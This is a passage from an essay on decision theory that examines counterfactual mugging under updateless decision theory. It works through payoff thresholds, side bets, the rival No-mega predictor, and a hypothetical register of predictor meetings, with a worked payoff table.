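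We can also test the analogy by shrinking the prize on tails while leaving the heads side unchanged. If your two answers always match and the Predictor is right 97 per cent of the time, paying on tails raises your chance of the tails prize from 3 to 97 per cent. Paying is therefore worth $100 as long as the prize is more than about $106. Below that, you expect to lose money on tails, and when the prize is zero you are facing Nesov's request. UDT recommends paying even then, but an agent that cares only about the outcome it has observed should refuse below that threshold. The argument that refusing leaves you worse off on both outcomes of the two-sided game also fails below it, since someone who refuses Nesov's request after tails is $100 better off on that outcome.

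A side bet can restore the certain gain, but only for someone who knows about the game before the toss. With a perfect Predictor, a payer who also stakes $5,050 on tails at even odds ends up with $10,000 − $5,050 on heads and $5,050 − $100 on tails, which is $4,950 either way. A refuser can't lock in any profit with a fair bet. But there was never much disagreement about the choice before the toss. Once the coin has landed tails, the bettor has already won $5,050 and still has to decide whether to give up $100 of it.

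The two-sided game therefore supports a weaker principle than the one Leong needs for the mugging. The weaker principle is that what you would have done on the other outcome can matter to you when a prediction about it determines what you receive. This does not imply that you should pay for benefits you could have received only on the other outcome.

### A Predictor that rewards refusal

Even someone who accepts UDT can doubt that it recommends paying. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who is as honest and perceptive as Omega but pays $10,000 only to people who would have refused Omega's request. No-mega doesn't toss a coin, ask for anything or offer a choice.

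The commenter then imagines a box with a number on it, which we can call n. When you open the box, No-mega comes out with probability n, and otherwise Omega comes out and plays the usual game. With perfect Predictors, the policies are worth

paying: $4,950 × (1 − n)

refusing: $10,000 × n.

Paying is better if n is below 33.1 per cent. A reply in the thread gives the limit as 9/29, or 31 per cent, because it sets the prize at 10 and the payment at 1, as if Omega asked for $1,000. Omega pays only if a coin lands heads, while No-mega pays without a coin toss, so one No-mega outweighs two Omegas.

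Lower accuracy hardly changes this limit if it affects both Predictors equally: at 97 per cent each, the limit is still 33.1 per cent. The limit changes a lot if only one Predictor is accurate. If Omega is right 97 per cent of the time and No-mega only 60 per cent, No-mega's rewards depend much less on what you would do, so paying is the better policy until n reaches about 70 per cent. You therefore have to estimate the odds of meeting each kind of Predictor together with how accurate each kind is.

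Commenters disagree about whether meeting Omega settles whether to pay. One argues that once you meet Omega, its existence is certain and No-mega's is still very unlikely. This is ordinary updating, but an agent that updates on Omega's arrival should presumably also update on the coin landing tails, and would then refuse to pay anyway. UDT uses the probability of each kind of predictor before the meeting. A commenter on *Does UDT Really Get Counterfactually Mugged?* says that the reason to pay is that muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. The person who raised the question was surprised that so many people leave this assumption unstated.

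Any particular odds are hard to defend without evidence. Both Predictors are inventions, and people can easily invent more. One commenter on Nesov's post adds a MetaOmega, who pays you exactly when No-mega would not. If every Predictor that rewards refusal has an equally likely mirror image that rewards payment, their effects cancel, and any extra likelihood of Omega itself is a reason to pay. But this argument assumes the symmetry without giving a reason to believe in it.

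A register of actual meetings would be better. No-mega explains the mugging to the people it visits, so they could report the visit whether or not they received money. If a random sample of eight meetings contained only Omegas, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that n is below the limit. To find out how accurate No-mega is, the witness could have it seal forecasts about people who are about to play Omega's game, and score them against the answers of those who get tails. The witness could score both Predictors against the same answers.

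UDT can use such a register without revising its beliefs, because its policy can be "pay if the register shows few No-megas, and otherwise refuse". One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* takes UDT to require a policy that you set now and never update. Another corrects him, explaining that an updateless agent can still act differently in different circumstances, as long as it does what its past self would have committed it to do in each.

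Suppose that, before looking at the register, you think two worlds are equally likely. In one, 90 per cent of meetings are with Omega and 10 per cent are with No-mega, and in the other the proportions are reversed. Suppose also that the register shows which world you are in, and that each Predictor forecasts what you would do after reading the register in your own world.

| Policy | Mostly Omegas | Mostly No-megas | Average |
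|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,455 | $495 | $2,475 |
| Always refuse | $1,000 | $9,000 | $5,000 |
| Follow the register | $4,455 | $9,000 | $6,728 |

Following the register is the best policy, so UDT recommends paying Omega in a world where Omegas are common and refusing where they are rare.

This result depends on what No-mega predicts. If it ignores the register in your world and predicts what you would do after reading one full of Omegas, somebody who follows the register would pay in the imagined case, so No-mega would give them nothing. Their average would fall to about $2,228, while always refusing would still be worth $5,000. Against this kind of No-mega, an agent using UDT has to rely on the odds it started with, whatever register it reads later. The original No-mega raises a similar doubt. It predicts what you would have done if you had never met it, and one commenter says that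 his own reward would depend on whether the person it imagines has heard of No-mega.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* raises the worry that UDT, starting from a broad range of beliefs, will obey random commands from imaginary gods. A commenter questions whether this problem is special to UDT, since any agent that reasons with probabilities could start out confident that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples, and so give up apples for life. Reasonable starting beliefs should prevent both mistakes.

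The comparison works well for gods who leave no evidence, but less well for a No-mega whose absence somebody could establish. An EDT agent that learned there were no No-megas in its world would stop taking them into account, but a UDT agent would keep giving weight to the worlds it once thought might contain them, if the No-megas there judge it by what it does here. A well-tested Omega and an empty register may therefore still not be enough to justify a UDT agent paying $100.
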